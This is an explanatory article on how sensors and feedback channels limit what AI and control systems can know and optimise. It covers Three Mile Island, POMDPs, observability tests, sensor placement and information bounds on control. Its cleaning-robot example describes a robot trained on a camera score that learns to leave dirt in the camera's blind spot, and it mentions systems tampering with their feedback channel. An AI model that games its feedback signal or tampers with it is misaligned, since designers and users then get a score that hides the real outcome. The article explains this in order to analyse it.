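# Sensors and feedback channels for AI systems, and how their limits shape what gets optimised

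## State, observation and feedback

An artificial intelligence (AI) system receives information about the world through sensors and feedback channels. Sensors provide the readings on which the system acts, such as camera images, temperatures or the text of a web page. Feedback channels provide judgements of how well the system is doing, such as a game score or a person's rating, which a training process uses to change the system's behaviour. Both provide measurements, which can be noisy, partial or wrong. Poor sensors may cause a system to act on a false picture of its surroundings, and with poor feedback it may become very good at producing something its designers never wanted. Research on these problems is spread across control theory (the engineering of keeping a physical quantity near a desired value), decision theory, economics and machine learning, which often use different names for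 the same thing.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979 involved no AI, but it illustrates most of the distinctions this subject needs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. Pumps outside the nuclear part of the plant stopped sending water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed, and the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out of it as steam.

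One of those instruments was a lamp, installed after an incident a year earlier in which the valve had also stuck open, presumably to detect this kind of failure. But the lamp showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

The operators also had no gauge showing whether water covered the reactor core. The vessel around the core was always full in normal running, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. They relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. That level was high, and emergency water threatened to fill the tank completely, which operators are supposed to avoid. They cut back the flow, and the core overheated. Nobody died, but *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) puts the cost at 973 million US dollars, using a 2012 figure.

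The valve was open and the water level was falling, but the indicator lamp was consistent with a closed valve and the level gauge showed a high level in the wrong tank. Cutting the flow was sensible given those readings but disastrous given the actual state of the plant. Better reasoning from the same two instruments might have helped a little, but a different instrument was the surer repair. The NRC's *Task II.D* records that the action plan following the accident called on every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to provide an indication of valve position in the control room.

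*Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*, a report of tests on six types of valve, describes one way to detect whether a relief valve is open, using a sensor that responds to the noise of steam flowing through it. The signal was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. If the valve stays open after a command to close, the noise continues and the sensor still picks it up. The sensor detects flow rather than the valve's position, but at Three Mile Island flow was closer to what the operators needed to know.

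### Describing a world seen through sensors

The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next or how good things are. At the reactor, it included the valve's position, the water in the vessel and the heat of the core. An *observation* is the information a sensor gives about the state. It may be noisy, and different states can produce the same observation, as when the lamp looked the same whether the valve was open or closed. The *target quantity* is the function of the state that the designers want to track or improve (water over the core), and a *proxy* is a measured quantity that people use in its place (water in the pressurizer). An *action* is what the system does at a given moment, and a *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on everything the system has observed and done so far.

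*Reward* is a number for how good a state is. The term can mean either *true reward*, which is how good the state is by the designers' standard, or *observed reward*, which is the score the system receives for it.

The standard mathematical description of acting under these conditions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- S, the set of possible states, and A, the set of possible actions;
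- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- b₀(s), the probability that the world starts in state s;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

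The task is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) and so on. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Partial observability* means that observations do not determine the state. When they do, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, and the policy can choose actions directly from the state.

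This definition does not require the system to receive R as it runs. A planner that has the whole model can compute the reward of any state it considers. A system that learns from experience has no such model, so it needs scores. The scores it receives are the observed reward, R̂, which equals R only if the feedback channel is accurate.

The system may also not know the rules of its world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a thesis on agents that must handle new tasks without practice, argues that in real applications the dynamics (the rule T) and the rewards are often only partly observed, as well as the states. A modeller can represent an unknown rule in the POMDP as a component of the state that never changes, and the system then has to infer it like any other hidden fact.

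### Belief, and two kinds of error

A system that cannot see the state can still keep a *belief state*: a probability for each possible state, given all observations and actions so far. Suppose its belief is b, it takes action a and it observes o. Its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a).

The sum over s gives the predicted probability of each new state, based on the old belief and the action. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the actual reading likely. The last term is the overall probability of the reading, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the model is correct, the belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the next choice, so the best policy needs no other memory.

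Take a cleaning robot and a room that is clean with probability 0.5. A camera always reports "clean" when the room is clean, and it also reports "clean" 40% of the time when the room is dirty. Nothing in the room changes, so only the observation matters. One "clean" report gives

0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71.

If the camera's errors are independent from one picture to the next, each "clean" report multiplies the odds that the room is clean by 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. The odds go from 1 to 2.5 to 6.25, so the probability is 0.86 after two such reports and 0.9999 after ten.

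Suppose instead that the camera misses 40% of dirty rooms because all the dirt in them lies in its fixed blind spot. There are then three possible states: clean (0.5), dirty in view (0.3) and dirty out of view (0.2). The first "clean" report rules out dirt in view, so the probability that the room is clean rises to 0.5/0.7, again 0.71. Both remaining states always produce a "clean" report, so further reports do not change this probability. The camera's error rate on a single picture is the same in both cases, so no test of single pictures could distinguish them.

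If a camera has a blind spot but the robot using it assumes independent errors, ten pictures reported as "clean" will make the robot 99.99% sure that the room is clean, when the evidence supports 71%. A robot that gives even odds to independent errors and a blind spot does better. Its confidence rises with further "clean" reports but never passes 83%, because those reports cannot rule out that the camera is missing the same dirt every time.

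The same split appears in ordinary measurement. Suppose each of n thermometer readings has an independent random error with variance σ², and all of them share an offset β. The expected squared error of their average is β² + σ²/n. Taking more readings shrinks the random term, σ²/n, towards zero but leaves the systematic term, β², unchanged. An operator at Three Mile Island would have learned no more about the valve from checking the lamp ten times than from checking it once. Systematic error can be reduced by adding a reading with a different cause of failure, such as one from a second camera in another corner, or by moving the first camera.

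This difference can change what the robot should do. Suppose sweeping the room loses 2 units of true reward and makes it clean, leaving a dirty room loses 10, and leaving a clean room loses nothing. If the robot knows about the camera's blind spot, its belief that the room is clean is 0.71, so leaving has an expected loss of about 2.9 and it should sweep. If it treats the camera's errors as independent, the same two pictures raise its belief to 0.86, so the expected loss of leaving falls to about 1.4 and it should leave.

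### Readings to act on and scores to learn from

So far the camera has been a sensor, which the robot uses to find out about the room in pursuit of a fixed goal. The same camera can also be used to score the robot. Suppose the designers train the robot on a program that takes a final picture, deducts 10 if the picture shows dirt, and deducts 2 if the robot has swept. The camera is now a *feedback channel*, the route by which a judgement of the system's performance reaches the system or its training process. The program's score is the *feedback signal*. If the only dirt is in the camera's blind spot, leaving now scores 0 and sweeping scores minus 2, so training will favour leaving.

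A dust detector would fix the first robot, whose goal is a clean room but which lacks information. It would not fix the second, because even if that robot could detect the hidden dirt, its training would have given it no reason to sweep it up. Better sensors may even make matters worse, since they can help a system tell which dirt affects its score.

Jeen's experiment is close to a controlled comparison of the two routes. It tested forward-backward representations, a method in which one part identifies the task and other parts identify the current state and choose the action. Jeen added random noise to the states of a simulated walking robot and passed the noisy observations to different parts in turn. The agent misidentified the task when the noise entered the first part, the state when it entered the others, and both when it entered all of them. Jeen's remedy is to add memory models that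 compress the history of observations and actions, a learned counterpart to the belief state. Memory can average away random noise like this, but the test is not evidence that memory would help against a blind spot.

Feedback involves three parties, each with a limited view, and their limits may differ. The *acting system* has only its observations. The *evaluator* is the person or program whose judgement supplies the feedback signal. It observes the state through its own sensor and may see less than the system it judges. The *designer* chooses the sensors, the evaluator and the assumptions behind both, usually before the system meets the situations that will test them. In the cleaning example, the robot may have information about the hidden dirt that the scoring program cannot get, and the designer may never have considered that cameras have blind spots. The missing water gauge at Three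 Mile Island was a designer's error of this sort. Omitting it was reasonable on the assumption that the vessel was always full, but that assumption became false at the start of the accident. A channel can also go wrong because the system itself interferes with it, which is called *tampering*. The cleaning example doesn't require tampering, since the second robot follows its score without touching its camera.

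### Regret

Systems with such different handicaps can be compared by their *regret*, which is how much less true reward a system obtains than the best policy for the actual world would have obtained. If J(π, w) is the expected total true reward that policy π earns in world w, the regret of π in w is the highest J that any policy reaches in w, minus J(π, w). Because regret is measured in true reward, a system can have a perfect score and still have large regret.

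The second robot does this. When dirt lies in the blind spot, the best policy is to sweep, which loses 2. The robot leaves and loses 10, so its regret is 8, though nothing is deducted from its score. The cautious robot, which sweeps at a belief of 0.71, has no regret in that room but a regret of 2 whenever the room was already clean.

Some regret of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the camera is the only sensor and the only source of the score. A clean room and a room with hidden dirt are then *indistinguishable worlds*, because they produce the same observations and feedback whatever the robot does. A policy that sweeps with probability p has a regret of 2p in the clean room and 8(1 − p) in the dirty one. The worst-case regret is lowest at p = 0.8, where both are 1.6. No program can guarantee a lower regret with that camera, and further training does not help because it only adds more of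 the same data.

Regret is harder to measure than to define, because measuring it requires knowing both the true reward and the best policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a thesis, includes a method called MADRID that estimates regret while searching for situations in a football video game that a trained team handles badly. MADRID alters a stored situation, estimates the team's regret by comparing the team with a reference policy, and keeps the situations where the regret is higher. The reference policy may be far from the best, so the comparison tends to understate the true regret, but a large gap still proves that better play was possible. The method also relies on a score that everyone accepts as the true reward, which a video game provides but a dirty room does not.

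## Which sensors are enough to track a quantity

The blind spot in the cleaning example was permanent because the hidden dirt never affected anything the camera could see. Many other hidden quantities do affect something that is measured. Water flowing from an unmeasured tank into a measured one raises the measured level, and undetected infections lead to recorded deaths. Control theory has exact tests for whether such measurements are enough to work out the hidden quantity. These tests all assume that the model of the system's dynamics is correct.

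### Two tanks and Kalman's test

Suppose that at each step half the water in tank 1 flows into tank 2, which keeps everything it receives. If the levels are x₁ and x₂ now, then one step later they are

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ and x₂′ = 0.5x₁ + x₂.

Suppose half of what is in tank 1 flows into tank 2 between readings, and nothing flows back. If a sensor on tank 2 reads 4 and then 6, the tank gained 2, so tank 1 held 4 at the first reading and holds 2 at the second. The sensor on tank 2 is therefore enough to track both levels. A sensor on tank 1 can't be used to work out the level of tank 2, because it would read 4, 2, 1 and so on whether tank 2 was empty or nearly overflowing.

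A system is *observable* if someone with a correct model can work out its full state from its sensor readings over time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the idea around 1960, with a test for linear systems, in which each new level is a weighted sum of the old ones. Write the dynamics as x′ = Ax and the readings as y = Cx, where x is the list of state variables and A is now a matrix of weights rather than a set of actions. Successive readings are then Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. For a system with n state variables, stack the matrices C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ into one tall matrix, Q. The system is observable exactly when

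rank(Q) = n.

The rank is the number of independent equations that the readings supply, and solving for n unknowns requires n of them. Later readings add no independent equations, because their rows are combinations of the rows already in Q.

With the sensor on tank 2, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0.5, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. With the sensor on tank 1, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). The rank is 1, and x₂ never affects a reading because the second column is all zeros.

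Engineers usually do this inference continuously, with a program called a *state observer*. It runs a copy of the model alongside the real system, compares the copy's predicted reading with the actual one, and adjusts the copy's state to reduce the difference. The Kalman filter is a well-known example and amounts to belief updating for a linear system with normally distributed noise.

### Observable but badly estimated

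The level inferred for tank 1 is twice the difference between the two readings. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1, the difference can be wrong by 0.2 and the inferred level by 0.4. Readings of 3.9 and 6.1, for instance, would put tank 1 at 4.4 instead of 4. If only 1% of tank 1 flowed out at each step, the multiplier would be 100 and the error could reach 20. The rank is 2 in both cases, because Kalman's test checks only whether a hidden quantity affects the readings at all, however slightly.

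A longer record can help. With a 1% flow, tank 2 has received about 63% of tank 1's original contents after 100 steps, so the first and last readings give the original level to within about 0.32. But this estimate is available only after 100 steps, and it depends on the flow staying at 1% throughout.

Some methods therefore grade sensors by how well the state could be estimated from their readings. In *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks*, Haber, Molnar and Motter (2017) calculate how much each reading would change if each starting value changed slightly. They put these sensitivities in a matrix J and choose the sensors that make the determinant of JᵀJ as large as possible. For two readings of tank 2, the determinant is 0.25 when half the water flows out and 0.0001 when 1% does. A value close to zero suggests that two quite different starting states would produce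 almost the same readings.

Errors also differ from one variable to another. In the original example, the same two readings give tank 2 to within 0.1 but tank 1 only to within 0.4. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, study this variation in large networks, where measurement noise can leave some combinations of variables much more uncertain than others. An average accuracy figure may therefore hide a large error in the quantity being tracked.

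### Errors that fade by themselves

If the sensor is back on tank 1 and tank 2 now leaks a fifth of its contents at each step, then x₂′ = 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂. The readings still don't depend on tank 2's level, and the rank is still 1. But an observer can calculate from the readings how much water flows into tank 2, so they can guess its starting level and simulate the level from there. The error in the guess shrinks by a fifth at each step because of the leak, so an initial error of 10 units falls to 8 after one step, about 1.1 after ten and about 0.1 after twenty.

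A system like this is *detectable*, meaning that anything its sensors cannot reveal decays to zero without correction. Detectability is weaker than observability but often enough for control. Without the leak, the system is not detectable, and an initial error of 10 stays at 10 forever.

The accuracy in the leaking case comes entirely from the model. If an unknown pipe adds 1 unit to tank 2 at each step, the observer's error settles at 5 units, because the leak then removes a fifth of the error, or 1 unit, at each step. The sensor on tank 1 does not detect the extra inflow, so the observer's predicted readings still match the real ones.

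### Tracking one quantity without the rest

Designers seldom need the whole state. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to know whether water covered the core, and could have managed without the exact condition of most other parts of the plant. Let z = Fx be the target quantity, where the matrix F picks out the variables or sums of variables that matter. The target is *functionally observable* if the readings determine z, even when they do not determine all of x. For linear systems this holds exactly when

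rank(Q with the rows of F added) = rank(Q).

In other words, the target must already be a combination of things that the readings reveal.

Suppose tanks 1 and 2 each send half their contents into tank 3 at every step, and the only sensor is on tank 3. Tank 3's first gain is half the total in the other two tanks, so the readings determine that total but not how it was divided. Three units in tank 1 and one in tank 2 produce the same readings as one in tank 1 and three in tank 2. The rows of Q are (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 1), with rank 2. Adding (1, 1, 0), which represents the total in tanks 1 and 2, leaves the rank at 2, so the sensor is enough to track that total. Adding (1, 0, 0), which represents tank 1 alone, raises the rank to 3, so the sensor is not enough to track how the total is split.

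Rank calculations become slow and numerically unreliable in systems with thousands of variables. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with conditions on a diagram. Each state variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first affects the second's rate of change. A target variable must have a path along the arrows to some sensor, because a sensor's readings contain information about a variable only if that variable affects them, directly or through other variables. The target must also not belong to any minimal *dilation*.

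A dilation is a group of variables whose arrows lead to fewer places than the group has members, and it is minimal if no smaller group inside it is also a dilation. Montanari and colleagues give an example with four variables. The first two never change, both affect the third, and the third affects the fourth, which has the sensor. The second variable has a path to the sensor, but it and the first affect only the third, so the readings reveal only a weighted sum of the two. A target that affects its own rate of change, as the level of a draining tank does, cannot belong to a minimal dilation.

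These conditions ignore the strengths of the connections, so they can hold even when a numerical coincidence stops the target from being functionally observable. The three tanks pass both conditions with tank 1 as the target, yet tank 1 is not functionally observable because tanks 1 and 2 drain at exactly the same rate. If tank 2 drained by a quarter at each step instead of a half, we could use the timing of the inflow to work out how much came from each tank. The theorem by Montanari and colleagues holds with probability 1 when the strengths vary independently, which excludes exact ties. Independence is a less safe assumption in engineered systems, which often contain identical parts. Near-ties are also a problem. If tank 2 drained by 49%, the split would be observable in principle but very hard to estimate.

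A ten-variable example in the same paper, with two sensors and one target, shows how much effort a narrow target can save. One of the other variables has no path to either sensor, so the rank of Q is 9 and the sensors can't determine the full state. A functional observer can still track the target by estimating two variables, the target and one helper. In a fully observable variant, an ordinary observer has to estimate all eight unmeasured variables, while the functional observer again needs only two.

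### Placing the fewest sensors

If no target belongs to a minimal dilation, only the path condition remains. Each possible sensor location then covers the targets that have a path to it, and the task is to find the smallest set of locations that together cover every target. Computer scientists call this problem *set cover*, and no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time.

Montanari and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the sensor that covers the most targets still uncovered. This can choose more sensors than necessary. Suppose there are six targets, and three possible sensors cover targets 2 to 5, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6 respectively. The greedy method starts with the first sensor because it covers four targets, then needs the other two to cover targets 1 and 6, although those two would have been enough on their own. But the number of sensors chosen is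 always within a known factor of the minimum, and the method can handle networks with tens of thousands of variables.

Tracking only the target quantities can take far fewer sensors than tracking everything. In the networks of chemical reactions that make up a cell's metabolism, Montanari and colleagues found that full observability required sensors on 8–16% of the chemicals. If the targets are a randomly chosen 1% of the chemicals, sensors on 0.17–0.24% of all the chemicals are enough. A single well-placed sensor could observe 78–85% of the chemicals in these networks. These counts come from the diagrams alone and do not allow for noise.

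With fewer sensors, the estimate also depends more on the model. In the ten-variable system, removing one of the two sensors leaves the target functionally observable, but the observer must then estimate seven variables instead of two. The estimate therefore relies on a longer chain of assumed relationships, any of which could be wrong.

Montanari and colleagues tested functional observers in two simulations. The first used a standard model of an electricity grid with 118 connection points and 54 generators. Eighteen sensors measured the phase of the alternating voltage. Just after a disturbance, an attacker replaced one sensor's data with data from a neighbouring point. For each disturbance, the researchers built 100 observers, each using half of the sensors, and compared their estimates with the received reading. After about a quarter of a second, the disagreement was clearly larger than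 it would have been without an attack. Designing these observers was up to 100 times faster than designing full-state ones, which matters when a grid's operating conditions keep changing. But every observer started with the correct phase and, apart from a linear approximation, used the right equations for the grid.

The second simulation followed an epidemic through US cities connected by air travel. The target was the number of infected people in 15 cities without adequate testing, and the sensors were death counts in four other cities. The full state was unobservable from these sensors. The outbreak began in Miami with 1,000 infections, but the observer started from a false guess of one infection in a randomly chosen city. Over 100 runs, it predicted when infections would peak much more accurately than a simulation that started from the same guess but received no data.

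This is good evidence that readings can correct a wrong initial estimate, even in a nonlinear system. It provides little evidence about whether they can compensate for a wrong model, because the observer used the same equations that generated the epidemic.

### Choosing sensors from the diagram alone

Liu, Slotine and Barabási made a bolder claim for diagrams in an earlier paper, *Observability of complex systems* (2013). They wanted to find sensors that reveal the whole state without having to know the strengths of the connections, which biologists rarely know. Their method sorts the variables into groups whose members all influence one another, directly or through other members. It then puts at least one sensor in each group that influences nothing outside itself. Tank 2 in the first example is a group of this kind with one member. They draw their arrows in the opposite direction to Montanari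 and colleagues, so in their diagrams these groups have no incoming arrows.

Liu and colleagues prove that these sensors are necessary in any system, linear or not, because no sensor elsewhere can carry information about a group that influences nothing outside itself. *Observability of Complex Systems: Finding the Gap* reached the same result by a different method, in a model of cell signalling with 100 variables. It tested 100 random sets of 50 sensors, and every set left some starting values undetermined. Those values all belonged to variables that had no sensor and influenced no other variable.

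Whether the sensors are also sufficient is more disputed. Liu and colleagues accept that the sensors often are not sufficient in linear systems, because of dilations, but claim that exceptions are extremely rare in networks of chemical reactions. When they applied a nonlinear version of the rank test to 1,000 randomly generated reaction systems, the chosen sensors failed only in systems that contained isolated reactions. In a simplified model of how cells break down sugar, measuring one chemical was enough to recover the other nine. For full metabolic networks, the method selected 96 of 1,668 chemicals in the bacterium *E. coli* and 293 of 2,763 in humans. Those networks were too large for the rank test, so the claim that their sensors are sufficient is extrapolated from smaller systems.

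The paper also includes an example of how the method can fail. Suppose a measured quantity grows at a rate x₂x₄, where x₄ is constant and x₂ grows by a fixed percentage. Doubling x₂ and halving x₄ leaves every reading unchanged, so the sensor can be used to find only their product, even though the diagram suggests that one sensor is enough.

Critics of the method of Liu and colleagues have focused on nonlinear systems, where the strength of a connection depends on the state. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (2018) considers the Rössler system, a set of three equations that produces chaotic motion. All three variables influence one another, so the method counts any of them as a suitable place for a sensor. But the third variable, z, responds to the first, x, only through the product of the two. When z is near zero, the product is near zero whatever x is, so a sensor on z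 gives almost no information about x. Removing this nonlinear connection from the diagram rules out z as a sensor location. The amended method still gives only necessary conditions.

Haber and colleagues tested this in practice by simulating masses on springs, measuring the positions of some masses and trying to recover the starting positions and velocities of all of them. With two masses, a sensor on either one worked when the forces were linear, but only a sensor on the smaller mass worked when they were nonlinear. Networks of four masses needed at least two sensors, even though their variables formed a single group and so, according to the diagram, should have needed only one. The best sensor positions also differed between two networks with identical diagrams but different physical parameters.

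Part of this disagreement is about what "enough" means. Letellier, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues (2018), in *A symbolic network-based nonlinear theory for dynamical systems observability*, analyse a five-variable model of the daily rhythm of a protein in fruit flies. They calculate a determinant that must be non-zero for readings to distinguish neighbouring states. A sensor on the fifth variable alone passes this yes-or-no test, because the determinant is non-zero at every possible concentration. But the determinant shrinks as two of the other concentrations rise, which makes states harder to tell apart. They give this sensor 0.30 on a scale where 1 is full observability, and they need to measure three variables to reach 1.

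A count from the diagram is therefore best read as a minimum. Liu and colleagues expected noise to increase the number of sensors required. *State-Robust Observability Measures for Sensor Selection in Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (2023) points out that in nonlinear systems the right choice of sensors also depends on the system's state. Most small changes in the starting state lead to a different selection, and designers usually don't know the starting state. The paper partly addresses this by averaging the measure of observability over many possible states. A fixed set of sensors chosen this way should do well on average but may do badly in rare states, which include most accidents.

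### When the model is wrong

Every inference so far has used the model to convert readings into hidden quantities. If 40% of tank 1 flows out at each step but the observer assumes 50%, it will infer from readings of 4 and 6 that the level was 4 when it was actually 5. More precise readings would not correct this error.

An observer can sometimes infer an unknown number in the model along with the rest of the state. Suppose the flow is unknown and a third reading of tank 2 is 7. Tank 2 gained 2 and then 1, so tank 1 must have lost half its contents between the two gains. If all that water went into tank 2, the flow is 50% and tank 1 started at 4. *Determining minimal output sets that ensure structural identifiability* applied this idea to an eleven-chemical example from Liu and colleagues. The sets of three sensors that revealed all the concentrations were also enough to determine the six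 unknown reaction rates. Someone still has to estimate those rates before using the sensors. Liu made the same point in *Through a sensor, clearly* (2013), a news article about the work, saying that nobody can build an observer that reconstructs the state without the parameters.

A missing connection is harder to deal with. In the tank example, inferring a flow of 50% from the readings required assuming that tank 1 has no other outlet. Suppose tank 1 started with 8 units, and at each step a quarter of its contents flowed into tank 2 and another quarter leaked into the ground. Tank 2 would again gain 2, then 1, then a half, and so on. Every reading would be the same as without the leak, but tank 1 would have started with twice as much water. An observer that assumes there is no leak will predict every reading perfectly, but may be wrong by a factor of two about how much water is in tank 1.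 Accurate predictions of the readings are therefore weak evidence that the observer has estimated the target correctly.

Telling these two worlds apart requires acting on the tanks, not just watching them. If someone pours 4 extra units into tank 1, the next gain in tank 2 rises by 2 units if there is no leak and by 1 if there is one.

Montanari and colleagues ran one test with an incorrect model, in which they randomly altered the connection strengths that their observers assumed in networks of 1,000 three-variable units. The smaller functional observer was about as accurate as the full-state observer. However, both observers had the right diagram, and only the connection strengths were wrong. They list a general theory of performance under bounded errors in the model and the measurements as an open problem.

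*The Observability Radius of Networks* (2016) studies robustness by measuring how much the strengths of a network's connections must change before part of its behaviour becomes unobservable. In the two-tank system, the connection from tank 1 to tank 2 would have to lose its full strength of 0.5, as it would if a valve between the tanks were closed.

The system's own actions can make such changes. In a linear system, actions with known effects aren't a problem, because the observer can subtract them. If the system pours 1 unit into tank 2 and the observer has a record of it, the estimate of tank 1 is unaffected. Without the record, the observer counts the extra unit as coming from tank 1 and raises its estimate of tank 1 by 2. Closing the valve causes a worse error because it changes the dynamics. Tank 2 then reads 6 twice in a row, and an observer built for an open valve estimates that tank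 1 is empty, however full it is. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way after the relief valve stuck open.

Large disturbances cause a similar problem in nonlinear systems. Montanari and colleagues built their grid observers around one stable operating condition, and those observers are reliable only while the grid tends to return to it. If a disturbance pushes the grid towards a different stable condition, engineers have to redesign the observers.

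The epidemic simulation assumes a fixed rate of contact between people in each city, so a controller that acts on the observer's estimates could easily make later estimates wrong. If a government imposed a lockdown based on the estimates, contact rates would fall, and the relation between deaths in four cities and infections in fifteen others would change. The observer would then need a model of the lockdown's effect, or enough new data to estimate the new rates.

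Montanari and colleagues propose using machine learning to build observers when the parameters are unknown. Nobody would then have to specify the parameters by hand, but a learned observer still depends on the relations in its training data. If the valve was always open when those data were collected, they include no readings with it shut.

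## How much information control needs, and when one sensor is better than another

A sensor that eventually determines a quantity may still be too slow or too coarse for controlling it. A controller has to counter disturbances as they arrive, so it matters how much information its sensors deliver at each step and what that information is about. Results from cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and animals), physics and control theory give minimum amounts of information needed for control. Statistics and economics offer ways to compare how useful different sensors are.

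### Matching the variety of disturbances

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the earliest of these results, the *law of requisite variety*, in the 1950s. Suppose a disturbance turns a nine-position dial forward from zero by 0 to 8 notches, and a regulator then tries to turn it back. If the regulator can make only three different turns, it must use at least one of them for three or more disturbances. Those disturbances put the dial in different positions, and turning it by the same amount from each leaves it in different positions again. At best, the regulator can limit the dial to three final positions.

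In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. If a spring pulls the dial back to zero, that assumption fails and the dial needs no regulator.

A coarse sensor has the same effect as a small set of responses. Suppose the regulator can make all nine turns, but its sensor reports only whether the disturbance was 0–2, 3–5 or 6–8 notches. The regulator can then use at most three different turns, so the dial still ends in at least three different places.

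### What feedback adds

In 2000 the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound on how much a sensor can help. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Nine equally likely positions have an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and a known position has an entropy of zero. The *mutual information* I(X; C) between a state X and a reading C is the average amount by which learning C lowers the entropy of X. If a controller acts on C and the state becomes X′, then

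H(X) − H(X′) ≤ D + I(X; C).

Here D is the most entropy that any action could remove, from any starting distribution, under *open-loop* control, which means acting without a sensor. Feedback can therefore improve on the best open-loop control by at most the information the sensor gathers.

The proof is short. After a reading, the remaining uncertainty about X is H(X) − I(X; C) on average. The controller then acts, and no action can reduce that uncertainty by more than D. Pooling the outcomes from different readings cannot lower the entropy, so the final entropy is at least H(X) − I(X; C) − D.

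Turning the dial blindly removes no uncertainty, so D is zero. The three-way sensor supplies log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which leaves at least 1.58 of the original 3.17 bits. This remainder is the entropy of three equally likely positions, which agrees with Ashby's law.

A noisy sensor supplies less information than a perfect one. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, the regulator wants it down, and the sensor reads it correctly 90% of the time. The sensor then supplies 0.53 bits. If the regulator flips the switch whenever the reading is "up", the switch is left up 10% of the time. This reduces its entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, the largest reduction the bound allows.

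Open-loop control is enough to remove the uncertainty for the cleaning robot. Sweeping makes the room clean whatever condition it was in, so the robot can guarantee a clean room without a camera. A camera can only prevent some unnecessary sweeping. The bound also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. A regulator that always leaves the dial at 5 removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it at zero.

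A sensor's position also affects how well a regulator can work. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) compare sensing an error with sensing its cause. A regulator that measures only the quantity it should hold steady cannot act until that quantity has moved, so some variation always remains. A regulator that senses the cause can in principle be perfect. In their example, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air detects the cold through its skin, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. A reflex that responds to blood temperature acts only as a reserve.

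Conant and Ashby conclude that error control is inferior, but their argument assumes that the regulator can sense the relevant causes. A sensor on the error detects, though late, the effects of causes that a sensor on a single cause would miss. At Three Mile Island, a gauge for the water level over the core would have shown the loss of water whichever valve had failed.

### Keeping up with a growing error

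Some quantities run away unless something corrects them, and a sensor must then keep supplying information. Suppose x triples at each step apart from the controller's correction u, so that x′ = 3x + u. The controller knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval, which reduces the width to L/2ᴿ. Then x triples, and the width becomes 3L/2ᴿ. The correction moves the interval but doesn't narrow it. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only if 2ᴿ > 3, or

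R > log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per step.

With one bit per step, the uncertainty grows by half each step, whatever the controller does, while two bits per step shrink it by a quarter. The requirement applies to the average rate. Alternating between one and two bits averages 1.5 bits per step, which is too few, since the uncertainty grows by an eighth every two steps. Sending two bits on three steps out of five and one bit on the others averages 1.6, which is just enough, since the uncertainty is multiplied by 243/256 every five steps.

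This is the simplest case of the *data-rate theorem*. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, published general versions for linear systems in 2004. For a system with several variables, the minimum rate is the sum of log₂|λ| over every growth factor λ (an eigenvalue of the matrix A) with magnitude above 1. Parts of the system that decay by themselves need no bits. Nair and Evans proved that the same threshold applies with unbounded random disturbances. Disturbances keep the uncertainty from shrinking to zero, however. If each step adds an unknown push from a range of width W, two bits per step hold the interval to a width of about 4W.

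The theorem assumes that the controller has the right model, that its corrections can be as large as necessary, and that every message arrives intact. Suppose instead that each message gives x exactly but is lost with probability p. A run of k losses has a probability of about pᵏ and multiplies the squared error by 9ᵏ. The average squared error therefore stays finite only if 9p < 1, so even a perfectly precise sensor fails this standard if it loses one message in nine.

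Under the theorem, only bits that narrow the range of x count towards the 1.58 bits needed. A camera picture contains millions of bits, so an AI system with a camera will seldom have too few in total, but if the camera is pointing the wrong way, none of them count.

### Does a good controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby made a stronger claim, that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. In their *good regulator theorem*, the system's state s has fixed probabilities, and the outcome ψ(r, s) depends on both the state and the regulator's response r. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome.

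Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever of the two is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses would produce that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. Its response is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

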